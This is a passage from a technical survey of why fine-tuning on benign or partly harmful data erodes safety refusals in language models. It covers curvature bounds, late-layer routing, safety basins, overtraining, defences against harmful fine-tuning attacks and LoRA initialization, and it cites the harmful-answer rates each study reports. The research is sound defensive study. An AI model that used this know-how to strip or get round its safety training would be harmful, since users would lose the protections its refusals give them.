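and training ends at (−2/3, −1/3), where both residuals are zero. All the curvature is in the loss. The model itself is linear, so the gradients of its outputs never change.

### Zero on average and zero for every example

In this example, the protected output has gradient (0, 1), and its kernel values with the two training examples are 1 and −1. These values cancel in the total gradient, but neither is zero.

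If we replace the training examples with two whose gradients are (1, 0) and (2, 0), again with residuals of 1, the total gradient is still (3, 0), so the first step is the same. But the kernel is now zero with each example, and the second weight never moves. A developer who looks only at the total gradient can't distinguish the safe dataset from the damaging one. The kernel values with each example do distinguish them, because in a linear model values that are all zero stay zero, and the old output doesn't change during training.

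Most fine-tuning also computes each gradient from a small batch of examples. If the first batch contains only the example with gradient (1, 1), the second weight moves immediately, so the total gradient can fail to predict even the first step.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study the same problem in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, using the whole space spanned by the training gradients. They consider how much moving the weights a distance of 1 in each direction in that space would change the model's outputs on other inputs. The smallest of these effects determines what they call the tangent-space overlap. They prove that if this overlap is positive and training is lazy, fine-tuning must change the other outputs by at least a certain amount. Limiting how far the weights move doesn't prevent this, because fitting the new examples requires some movement in the overlapping directions.

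Their theorem can prove that damage occurs but can't rule it out. In the bending example, the training gradients span the whole plane, including the direction (1, 0), which has no effect on the protected output. The tangent-space overlap is therefore zero, so the theorem gives no lower bound, but the protected output still falls by 1/3. The bound also weakens as the fine-tuning set grows. Awasthi and colleagues tested it only on linear and simple nonlinear models.

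### How strong the fourth-power bound is

If F is 100 for the second weight, the bending example has γ = √100 × 3 = 30. The alignment loss is then about

½ × 100 × (1.5t²)² = 112.5t⁴.

Very early in training, the loss grows roughly like t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies it by nearly 16. If the first gradient overlapped with the sensitive direction, the loss would grow like t², and doubling the time would multiply it by only 4. Fourth-power growth is slower at first, so a model can seem safe early in training.

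The loss grows as the fourth power of time only early in training. In the example, doubling the time from 0.01 to 0.02 multiplies the loss by about 15, but doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by only about 10. By the end of training, the loss has levelled off at about 5.6, so the early growth rate can't be used to predict the damage from a full training run.

The proof also has a gap because it leaves out the error in the formula ½δᵀFδ, which is of order ‖δ‖³. Most of the movement is in insensitive directions and grows in proportion to t, so this error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t.

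A small change to the example shows that the gap matters. If the protected output is δ₂ + δ₁²/6 instead of δ₂, its gradient at the checkpoint is still (0, 1), so all three parts of the condition still hold. But early in training δ₂ is about −1.5t² and δ₁²/6 is about +1.5t², so they cancel, leaving a change of order t³ and an alignment loss of order t⁶. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues consider sensitive directions that rotate during training and require the coupling to be stronger than the rotation. The three-part condition leaves out this requirement, which the modified example fails.

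If the first gradient is only approximately orthogonal, the bound also takes effect later. The term containing ε grows in proportion to t, so the lower bound is negative until the t² term overtakes it. Springer and colleagues describe the loss of alignment as inevitable under their condition, but the mathematics supports only the weaker claim that orthogonality at the start does not guarantee safety, and that we should expect fourth-power growth when curvature causes the damage and nothing cancels it.

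### Tests on two small models

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. They then sent each model 520 harmful requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the average scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
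| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

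Alpaca Top 100 is the set of harmless-looking examples that He and colleagues selected using gradients from Llama-2. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LLaMA with LoRA scored 1.10 after training on either summaries or mathematics, no higher than before. Mathematics had very different effects on the two models, so the dataset alone doesn't determine how harmful a model becomes.

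To relate these scores to geometry, they calculated an overlap score,

OS = (R ΔW)ᵀF(R ΔW),

where ΔW is the weight change in one part of the model, written as a list of numbers, and R is a random projection that compresses it to 4,096 numbers. Apart from the compression and a factor of ½, this is the formula for alignment loss.

Under full fine-tuning, the overlap scores for the bad-advice datasets resembled those for openly harmful data, and the scores for ordinary harmless data were much lower. But the score for Alpaca Top 100 wasn't clearly different from those for the harmless sets, even though full fine-tuning on it raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection added noise, or that Alpaca is too diverse. Mathematics is another exception, because full fine-tuning on it raised Qwen's harmfulness score to 3.42 despite its low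 overlap.

Under LoRA, the overlap score was not as clearly related to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues think LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, which would make the checkpoint's Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest the curvature term may matter more under LoRA.

They present the overlap score as a way to assess risk in advance, but as tested it uses the finished weight change, so a developer can't calculate it from the starting point and has to complete the training run first. The score can then usefully warn of damage without any harmful test requests.

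The experiments also did not measure the fourth-power rate. The harmfulness scores come only from before and after training, and Springer and colleagues did not estimate γ because they thought it would take too much computation. A direct test would record the KL divergence from the aligned checkpoint at many early steps. If curvature causes the damage, the divergence should rise about 16-fold when the training time doubles, compared with 4-fold if the first gradient already overlaps with safety.

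Estimating the coupling may also be easier than the paper suggests, since it doesn't require the full Hessian. One can take a tiny step down the gradient, subtract the new gradient from the old one and divide by the step size. In the bending example, a step of 0.01 changes the gradient from (3, 0) to (2.85, 0.03), which gives (0.15, −0.03) / 0.01 = (15, −3), exactly Hg. This is feasible for a dataset of 100 examples, although compressing the result and comparing it with F would still introduce errors.

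### A slow start without curvature

Springer and colleagues cite reports of models that stay safe for several steps and then fail quickly, and argue that fourth-power growth explains this pattern. A simpler explanation follows from *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, in which Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) derive how one training step changes the probability p of an aligned answer. They assume that the kernel's relative structure stays about the same during training. To first order, the change contains the factor p(1 − p), which rises from about 0.001 when p is 0.999 to 0.25 when p is 0.5.

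A steady change inside the model can therefore look like a sudden collapse in its behavior. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal start at 6.9 and fall by 0.1 at every step. The probability of refusal starts at 99.9% and is still 99.3% after 20 steps, but it is 71% after 60 steps and 25% after 80. The gradient overlaps with the refusal from the first step, even though the probability barely changes at first.

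Late onset is also far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes some models that learned a narrow task first and became broadly misaligned only with further training. In others, truthfulness declined while the model was still learning the task, so stopping early could not preserve truthfulness without also cutting task learning short. Late onset fits both explanations of a slow start. Distinguishing them would require measuring log-probabilities early in training, when the model still refuses almost every request.

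### When late layers stop acting on a refusal signal

Guo and colleagues explain the damage differently in their paper on safety routing. They argue that the model still detects a harmful request after fine-tuning, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal.

Researchers gave LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on about 10,000 refusals and then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers, as judged by GPT-4o mini, rose from 0% to 59.6%. At each stage, they measured each layer's sharpness, defined as the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix.

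The extra safety training reduced sharpness about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on Alpaca then made the middle layers even flatter, but raised sharpness 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer. In a control experiment with a model trained on science questions, the same fine-tuning raised the corresponding figure only 1.2-fold.

Part of this pattern may come from how sharpness was estimated. The matrix used in the estimate contains the squared gradient of a refusal's log-probability, and this gradient shrinks as the model becomes more certain of the refusal. An error ten times smaller would by itself reduce sharpness about 100-fold, and an error 3.3 times larger would raise it about 11-fold. The sharper final layer could therefore be a result of weakened refusals instead of their cause. But a general rise in error can't easily explain why the middle layers became flatter at the same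 time, so this flattening is better evidence for a change specific to the last layers.

Guo and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to the activations after each layer, which shows what word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and ended higher.

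The next experiment replaced activations in the fine-tuned model with those of the aligned model on the same request, one layer at a time. Replacing the final layer's output restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal and compliance. Only a normalization step and the output layer come after that point, so copying the final activations should restore almost the whole answer wherever the damage occurred. Replacing earlier activations had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the later layers can undo the effect of the aligned model's activations.

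The damage was easy to reverse. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety representations are intact, but it is weak evidence because a model that has learned ordinary English may continue an apology with a refusal whether or not it represents the request as harmful. Cao and colleagues' probes support the claim more directly, because they still separated harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning.

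If sharp late layers are the problem, training methods that avoid sharpness should help. Guo and colleagues tried LoRA and ASAM, an optimizer that favors flat regions of the loss. The table shows the original LLaMA chat model's rates of unsafe answers, which started at 6.2%.

| Method | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% |
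| LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% |

LoRA prevented the early collapse but not the later one. ASAM helped only a little with this model, but it helped more with Qwen2.5-7B at 100 examples, reducing the rate from 63.6% to 32.7%. Guo and colleagues did not report how well the models learned the Alpaca data under each method, so LoRA may have preserved refusals partly because the model learned less.

### Narrow safety basins

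In a third line of work, researchers move a model's weights in chosen directions and test how safe the model remains. Peng and colleagues (2024) found that random changes left a model safe up to a certain size, beyond which safety fell sharply, and called the safe region a safety basin. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this basin is much narrower in some directions than in others.

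The study defines the alignment direction as the aligned model's weights minus its weights before alignment. It finds a harmful direction by fine-tuning the aligned model on harmful examples, then measures the largest relative change that keeps the model below a set rate of unsafe answers.

| Model | Tolerance along the alignment direction | Tolerance along the harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
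| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated changes 13 to 67 times larger along the alignment direction. Moving the same distance from the checkpoint can therefore affect safety very differently depending on the direction.

Yang and colleagues go further and treat everything orthogonal to the alignment direction as dangerous, but orthogonality alone can't be enough to make an update dangerous. In Llama-2, harmful updates were almost orthogonal to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. Random directions were too, at 0.0085, and Peng and colleagues had found that models tolerate random changes fairly well.

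One method penalizes movement orthogonal to the alignment direction throughout training. This reduced unsafe answers, while penalizing movement along the alignment direction did not. The comparison may be weak evidence that direction matters, because typical updates have almost no component along the alignment direction. Penalizing that component would change little, while penalizing the rest shortens nearly the whole update. A penalty that shortened updates equally in every direction would be a better control.

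### Where the three accounts agree and differ

In all three accounts, safety depends on the direction in which the weights move as well as how far, so a small change in a sensitive direction can do more damage than a large change elsewhere. The accounts also imply that a developer can't judge safety from performance on the new task.

Springer and colleagues describe an update orthogonal to the sensitive directions as harmless at first, while Yang and colleagues treat updates as suspect when they are orthogonal to the alignment direction. These claims don't conflict, because the alignment direction is the direction in which the weights moved during alignment, and Yang and colleagues find that safety is relatively insensitive to further movement along it. The alignment direction is therefore a poor substitute for the most sensitive directions of the Fisher matrix.

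The disagreement about sharpness is larger. Springer and colleagues describe alignment as concentrated in a few sharply curved directions, while Guo and colleagues find that safety training makes the model flatter. A flatter model can still have this concentration, because a matrix can be small overall and have most of its size in a few directions. But the fourth-power bound depends on absolute size, so if the Fisher matrix F is 100 times smaller at the aligned checkpoint and the fine-tuning loss is unchanged, the predicted alignment loss is also 100 times smaller. Measuring F at a very flat checkpoint could therefore badly underestimate the damage, because F changes as soon as refusals weaken.

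The accounts also differ on the role of the first gradient. Springer and colleagues emphasize a case where it has almost no effect on safety. Guo and colleagues found that choosing data with little gradient conflict sometimes reduced the damage. With one selection method and a model given 256 extra refusal examples, the rate of unsafe answers was 54.2% after fine-tuning on the least conflicting data and 83.0% after fine-tuning on random data. With another method and 10,000 extra refusal examples, the least conflicting data did slightly more damage than random data (70.6% against 63.4%). Gradient conflict therefore seems to influence the damage without fully explaining it. Neither study measured whether curvature accounts for the rest.

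It remains unclear how much of the internal safety structure survives. Bach and colleagues, who propose a way to restore lost alignment, find that fine-tuned models preserve the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, which partly supports the routing account. They conclude that safety behavior moves to less influential parts of weight space rather than being erased. By contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples steadily moves the internal directions that support refusal away from their original positions. The training data may explain the difference, because examples of harmful compliance directly oppose refusal, while Alpaca mostly doesn't involve it. The fourth-power theory can't distinguish between these possibilities because its alignment loss measures only the model's answers.

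## How a checkpoint's training history affects what fine-tuning erases

The sensitive directions described in the last section result from a checkpoint's earlier training. Two checkpoints with the same architecture and similar test scores can therefore lose different amounts of pretrained behavior under the same fine-tuning.

### More pretraining, more forgetting

Longer pretraining can produce a worse starting point for fine-tuning, although developers usually assume it produces a better one. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on the same data, using the learning rate that worked best for the new task. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving up to the last one, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH,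 a set of conversations for training assistants, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint on a test of instruction following, and 2% lower on school science questions. Overall, it performed only as well as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. When they fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving scores on that task but made the models lose more of their older abilities. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, so larger models may need more pretraining before the effect appears, or may never show it.

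To find out what had changed inside the checkpoints, the researchers pretrained small models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens, added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights, and measured perplexity on ordinary web text. The noise did more damage the longer a model had trained. Up to a point, longer pretraining still lowered perplexity after the noise, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew. Beyond that point, further pretraining made the noisy model worse, and the turning point came earlier when the noise was larger. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best rate for each model removed the decline after fine-tuning on some tasks, but not on mathematics, code or two of the classification tasks.

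A linear network with two layers offers an explanation. Starting from small weights, it learns the features of its task one after another, strongest first. Noise in one layer is multiplied by the weights in the other, so every newly learned feature gives the noise more to act on. In the idealized case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the expected loss of the noisy network by

(2dγ² − σ)σ,

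where d is the number of inputs and γ² the variance of the noise. With d = 100 and γ = 0.1, this is (2 − σ)σ. A feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 3, but a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. The weak features that pretraining learns last are the ones that cost more than they contribute.

Fine-tuning in this network similarly moves features learned in pretraining to the strength the new task requires and leaves unlearned features at zero. Suppose a feature should have strength 1 in the old task and 3 in the new one. A network that never learned the feature has an error of 1² = 1 on the old task, while a network that learned it and then adapted it has an error of (3 − 1)² = 4. The first network forgets less only because it can't learn this part of the new task either. The theory therefore explains the loss of old abilities better than why the longest-trained OLMo-1B also did worse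 at following instructions.

### The learning-rate schedule

Developers usually lower the learning rate during a pretraining run, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in learning rate as well as token count. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, makes later checkpoints fragile.

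The argument starts from sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If the curvature in some direction is h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. Training at a rate of 0.01 therefore can't settle where the curvature exceeds 200, while a rate of 0.001 allows up to 2,000. Networks tend to grow sharper until they reach this limit, so lowering the rate lets them grow sharper. Language models are trained with more complicated optimizers, for which the limit is only a rough guide.

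Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of five language models by measuring how much random noise in the weights changed their predictions. Two of them, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, had trained at a constant learning rate before a final decay. Their sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning and the rotation of internal representations increased at the same point. Token count alone is a poor explanation for this increase, because SmolLM3 had processed many more tokens during the constant phase without becoming more fragile.

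The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. In the controlled experiments of Springer and colleagues, every model's learning rate fell to zero, but models with more pretraining were still more sensitive. Springer and colleagues stretched the schedule to fit the length of each run, so longer runs also spent more steps at low rates. This may reconcile the two results, and runs of different lengths with identical decay phases would test it. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also estimate sharpness with nearly the same noise test that revealed the fragility, so the estimate is better evidence of when fragility appears than of what causes it.

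Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, provide stronger evidence because they changed the sharpness deliberately. For a small weight change Δ, they approximate forgetting as

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½‖Δ‖²κ,

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. This is the earlier formula for alignment loss, applied to pretraining. To reduce κ, they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favors flat regions.

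A 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised its pretraining loss by 0.5 when it had been pretrained with the standard optimizer, and by 0.1 when it had been pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Both versions learned the code equally well. Higher peak learning rates and shorter learning-rate decay phases in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the model worse before fine-tuning. Decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining produced the best model before fine-tuning, but decaying it over the last 5% produced the model that forgot least.

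SAM roughly doubles the compute needed for training, so Watts and colleagues also tried using it for only the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo-2-1B's training, after the model had already processed 4 trillion. The resulting model scored slightly lower on general benchmarks than the standard version (42.9 against 43.2). It lost 31% less performance than the standard version when fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instruction data, but it did no better when fine-tuned on texts about music.

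None of these measurements covers refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the model that safety training had flattened still lost many of its refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data.

The learning rate in fine-tuning also affects how much a model loses. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters each at several learning rates and found that, at equal training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. Doubling the size of a step doubles how far it rotates the model's internal representations, but less than doubles the drop in training loss. A run with larger steps has therefore rotated the representations further by the time it reaches the same loss.

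The diagonal networks from earlier behave the same way. When training started from identical pretrained weights, small steps kept many inherited features that the new task didn't need, while large steps removed them. So the starting point alone doesn't determine what survives. Rofin and colleagues recommend the lowest learning rate that doesn't harm the new task, but because they compared training loss, their results don't show how low that is.

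### Do models return to their pretraining behavior?

Alignment training uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that, because of this, models tend to return to their pretraining behavior when further training disturbs them. They call this tendency elasticity.

They measure it through data compression. A model that gives a piece of text the probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well has a short code. Their theorem considers a model trained on a large dataset (pretraining), a small one (alignment) and a still smaller third one (the disturbance). As the third dataset grows, compression of the small dataset worsens faster than compression of the large one, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data,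 alignment should deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast. (The printed definition of the compression measure seems to have its sign reversed, since by that definition both datasets would become easier to compress.)

The theorem treats the three datasets as if the model learned them together, so it ignores the order of training. It can explain why behavior learned from little data is fragile, but it doesn't show whether behavior learned late is more fragile than behavior learned early from the same amount of data. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main limitation.

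The researchers tested two predictions. The first is that moving a model back toward its original behavior is easier than moving it forward. They saved three snapshots during fine-tuning, collected answers from each, and trained earlier snapshots on later snapshots' answers (forward) and later snapshots on earlier snapshots' answers (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons. For Llama2-7B on Alpaca, for example, the losses between the first two snapshots were 0.159 backward and 0.202 forward. But the two directions use different texts, and more predictable text gives a lower loss whether or not the model tends to return to its original behavior. Subtracting each text's loss under the snapshot that generated it would make the comparison fairer.

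The second prediction is that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but their safety scores then fell faster and ended lower. Scores also fell faster at first in larger models, and in TinyLlama checkpoints pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in those pretrained on 2 trillion. The TinyLlama result resembles catastrophic overtraining, and differences in learning rate between the checkpoints could also have contributed to it.

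Training on unsafe answers pushes a model toward unsafe behavior whether or not it tends to return to its pretrained behavior, so these experiments don't isolate that tendency. Harmless data would be a better test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea toward harmless data and proposes that a return is most likely with examples where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. Those examples also produce the largest errors, and therefore large updates, so they could do more damage even if the model had no tendency to return. Models can also regain safe behavior quickly, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where a few refusal examples restored refusals that fine-tuning had removed.

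### Hardening a checkpoint before release

Some developers try to prepare a model during alignment so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Most of this work is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. Because the preparation changes only the checkpoint, it is a direct test of how much the starting point can protect a model.

Vaccine, an early method, trains the model to keep refusing while its internal representations are disturbed. At each step, it finds the disturbance of limited size that most increases the alignment loss, then updates the weights to withstand it. Its successor, described by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also uses examples of harmful answers. Let f(w) be the loss on refusals and h(w) the loss on harmful answers. Booster minimizes

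f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)].

The term in brackets measures how much one simulated harmful training step of length α would reduce the harmful loss h(w). For small α, this is about α‖∇h(w)‖. With the defaults λ = 5 and α = 0.1, Booster adds a penalty of about 0.5‖∇h(w)‖, which favors checkpoints where harmful training starts slowly.

Differentiating the simulated step exactly would require second derivatives. Booster ignores them and uses the update

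w ← w − η[∇f(w) + λ(∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))],

where w′ is the point after the simulated step. This takes three gradient calculations per update, and raised the time for alignment from 0.54 to 1.86 hours in the main experiment.

Huang and colleagues aligned Llama2-7B with each method, then fine-tuned each resulting model on 1,000 examples that mixed film reviews with harmful answers. The table shows how often each model then answered 1,000 unseen harmful requests harmfully, as judged by a moderation model trained for the purpose.

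| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 12.1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |

When the data included harmful examples, accuracy on the film reviews was about the same for all three methods. Without harmful examples, it was 81.5% for ordinary alignment, 90.8% for Vaccine and 92.9% for Booster. But the protection weakened with more training data. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them harmful, the rate of harmful responses was 50.9% for Booster and 75.3% for ordinary alignment.

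The model f = uv shows why a flat start can't protect a model indefinitely. At (0.01, 0.01) both slopes are only 0.01, so training toward a higher output begins very slowly. But every step increases u and v, which makes the slopes larger, and training eventually becomes fast. Booster controls the slope only at the checkpoint, so the slope can still grow during fine-tuning.

Booster also depends on careful settings. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the harmful-answer rate to 72.4%, far worse than ordinary alignment. The rate was 5.1% when Booster had 50 harmful examples to learn from, but 54.0% when it had only 20. These examples came from the same source as the harmful data in the simulated attack. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes the lack of systematic tests with other kinds of harmful data.

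Booster has done better than Vaccine in later tests. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared both with ordinary alignment on three models and three tasks, with 20% harmful data. Booster lowered the harmful-answer rate in all nine cases, but Vaccine raised it in six. With Gemma2-9B and film reviews, the rates were 40.8% for ordinary alignment, 51.7% for Vaccine and 28.5% for Booster. A variant of Vaccine that disturbs only the layers most relevant to safety did better in at least one replication, *TamperBench* (2026), which obtained a harmful-answer rate of 7%, compared with 15% in the original paper.

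Standard safety tests at release may not distinguish hardened models from one another. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), models aligned with Vaccine, Booster or a combination of the two all refused every harmful request before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on partly harmful data, the Vaccine model refused 30%, the Booster model 50% and the combined model 20%. The combined model refused least often but produced the least harmful content according to a moderation model, so the ranking depends on the measure.

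Nguyen and colleagues propose a stronger method, BECON. It combines a penalty like Booster's with terms that slow gradient descent by making the harmful loss much steeper in some directions than in others. In a test against an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful data alone, the harmful-answer rate was 1.0% after five passes over the data, 27.5% after 20 and 52.5% after 100. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) simulates stronger attacks during alignment and reports much lower attack success than with Vaccine or Booster, even with tuned settings for both.

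These experiments provide little evidence about harmless fine-tuning, which is what most customers intend, because film reviews hardly damage refusals in the first place, as the first row of the table shows. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics without harmful examples, the rates were 2.1% for ordinary alignment, 1.3% for Vaccine and 1.4% for Booster. Instruction-style data such as Alpaca is the more serious threat. In the closest test, which used instruction data containing 10% harmful examples, Huang and colleagues found discouraging rates of 40.7% for ordinary alignment, 43.4% for Vaccine and 36.7% for Booster. They trained for five times as many passes in this test as on film reviews, which may also have weakened the protection.

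### Putting alignment data into pretraining

If alignment behavior is fragile because models learn it late in training, moving alignment data into pretraining should help the behavior survive. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start for one group of models, after 20% of the tokens for a second and after 60% for a third. They trained a fourth group only on text filtered for safety. The safety data consisted of refusals and of harmful passages rewritten to explain the dangers. In some runs they also added tags that marked harmful text. All the models then had the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass over harmless school mathematics.

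The timing of the safety data made the clearest difference after fine-tuning on mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the models that had received safety data from 20% of the way through pretraining onward complied least with harmful requests, as judged by a separate model, and starting early was generally better than starting late. With a search procedure that uses the tags to discard risky continuations, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked best.

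These results favor introducing safety data fairly early, but models that started earlier also got more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity can't fully explain the results. The safety data also continued until the end of pretraining once introduced, so the experiment can't show whether early learning lasts longer just because it happened early.

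In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the effects of early and late training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and gave some of them additional synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. They then measured how often each model chose the misaligned option when given two actions. Adding the documents throughout pretraining lowered this share from 45% to 9%. Both models were then trained further on conversations and preferences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained without them.

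They then compared this with adding the documents only in the last 1% of training. Before the conversation training, adding them late had the larger effect. Afterwards, the model that had seen them throughout made slightly fewer misaligned choices (13.2% against 15.2%). This reversal is what one would expect if late learning fades faster, but the difference is only two points, from one training run each, and the model that had seen the documents throughout had seen about ten times as many of them.

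Tice and colleagues also trained a model that saw extra documents about misaligned AI throughout pretraining. It chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model (51% against 45%), but less often after both had the same conversation training. This reversal doesn't fit the idea that models are simply pulled back toward their pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

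They also report that the benefits of the good examples persisted through benign tampering, meaning later changes made without harmful intent, but that the examples did not protect against emergent misalignment. A cleaner test of timing would give several models the same number of refusals early, midway or late in pretraining, then fine-tune all of them on Alpaca. It would also have to control for the learning rate, because otherwise the model would see the late refusals while the rate was falling and the model was growing sharper.

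## How an adapter's starting values steer its updates

A developer who downloads a checkpoint can choose a LoRA adapter's starting values, though not the checkpoint's training history. These values determine which parts of the full gradient the adapter follows in its first steps, and some of their influence lasts until training ends.

### The gradients of A and B

For one layer with input x, let G be the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for the weight matrix. For a single example, G = gxᵀ, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. With an adapter, the layer outputs Wx + BAx, and the chain rule gives

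gradient of B = GAᵀ and gradient of A = BᵀG.

A step of size η therefore changes the product BA by about

−η(GAᵀA + BBᵀG),

plus a term of order η². He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, use this expression to relate LoRA to full fine-tuning. The term GAᵀA keeps the part of the full gradient that reads input directions already present in the rows of A. The term BBᵀG keeps the part that writes to output directions already present in the columns of B.

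The standard initialization sets B to zero, so only B changes in the first step, and the first weight change is −ηGA₀ᵀA₀, where η is the learning rate, G is the gradient for the full weight matrix, and A₀ is the starting value of A. If the rows of A₀ are orthogonal and have unit length, A₀ᵀA₀ is exactly the projection onto the space they span. Random rows with thousands of entries are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length, so the first change is roughly proportional to the full gradient projected onto a random r-dimensional space. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and r = 16, this projection keeps on average 1/256 of the gradient's squared length.

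The rows of A's gradient are instead restricted to combinations of the fine-tuning inputs, because G is a sum of terms gxᵀ. Under plain gradient descent, each row of A therefore equals its starting value in A₀ plus a combination of those inputs. For an old input x orthogonal to all of them, Ax stays at A₀x. B can still change, so the adapter shifts the output on x by BA₀x, and the starting value of A continues to matter however long training lasts.

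For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the adapter starts with A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = 0. The training input is (1, 0), and its output should rise by 1. In the first step, the output for an old input, (0, 1), rises by a third more than the output for the training input, because A gives the old input more weight. A then moves toward (1, 0), and with very small steps the old output has risen by 0.73 by the end of training. If the adapter instead starts with A = (0, 0) and B = 1, A can only become a multiple of (1, 0), so the old output never changes. It wouldn't change under full fine-tuning either.

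This protection is weaker in practice. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so A can leave the span of the inputs. The internal activations of two different prompts are also rarely orthogonal.

### Which matrix starts at zero

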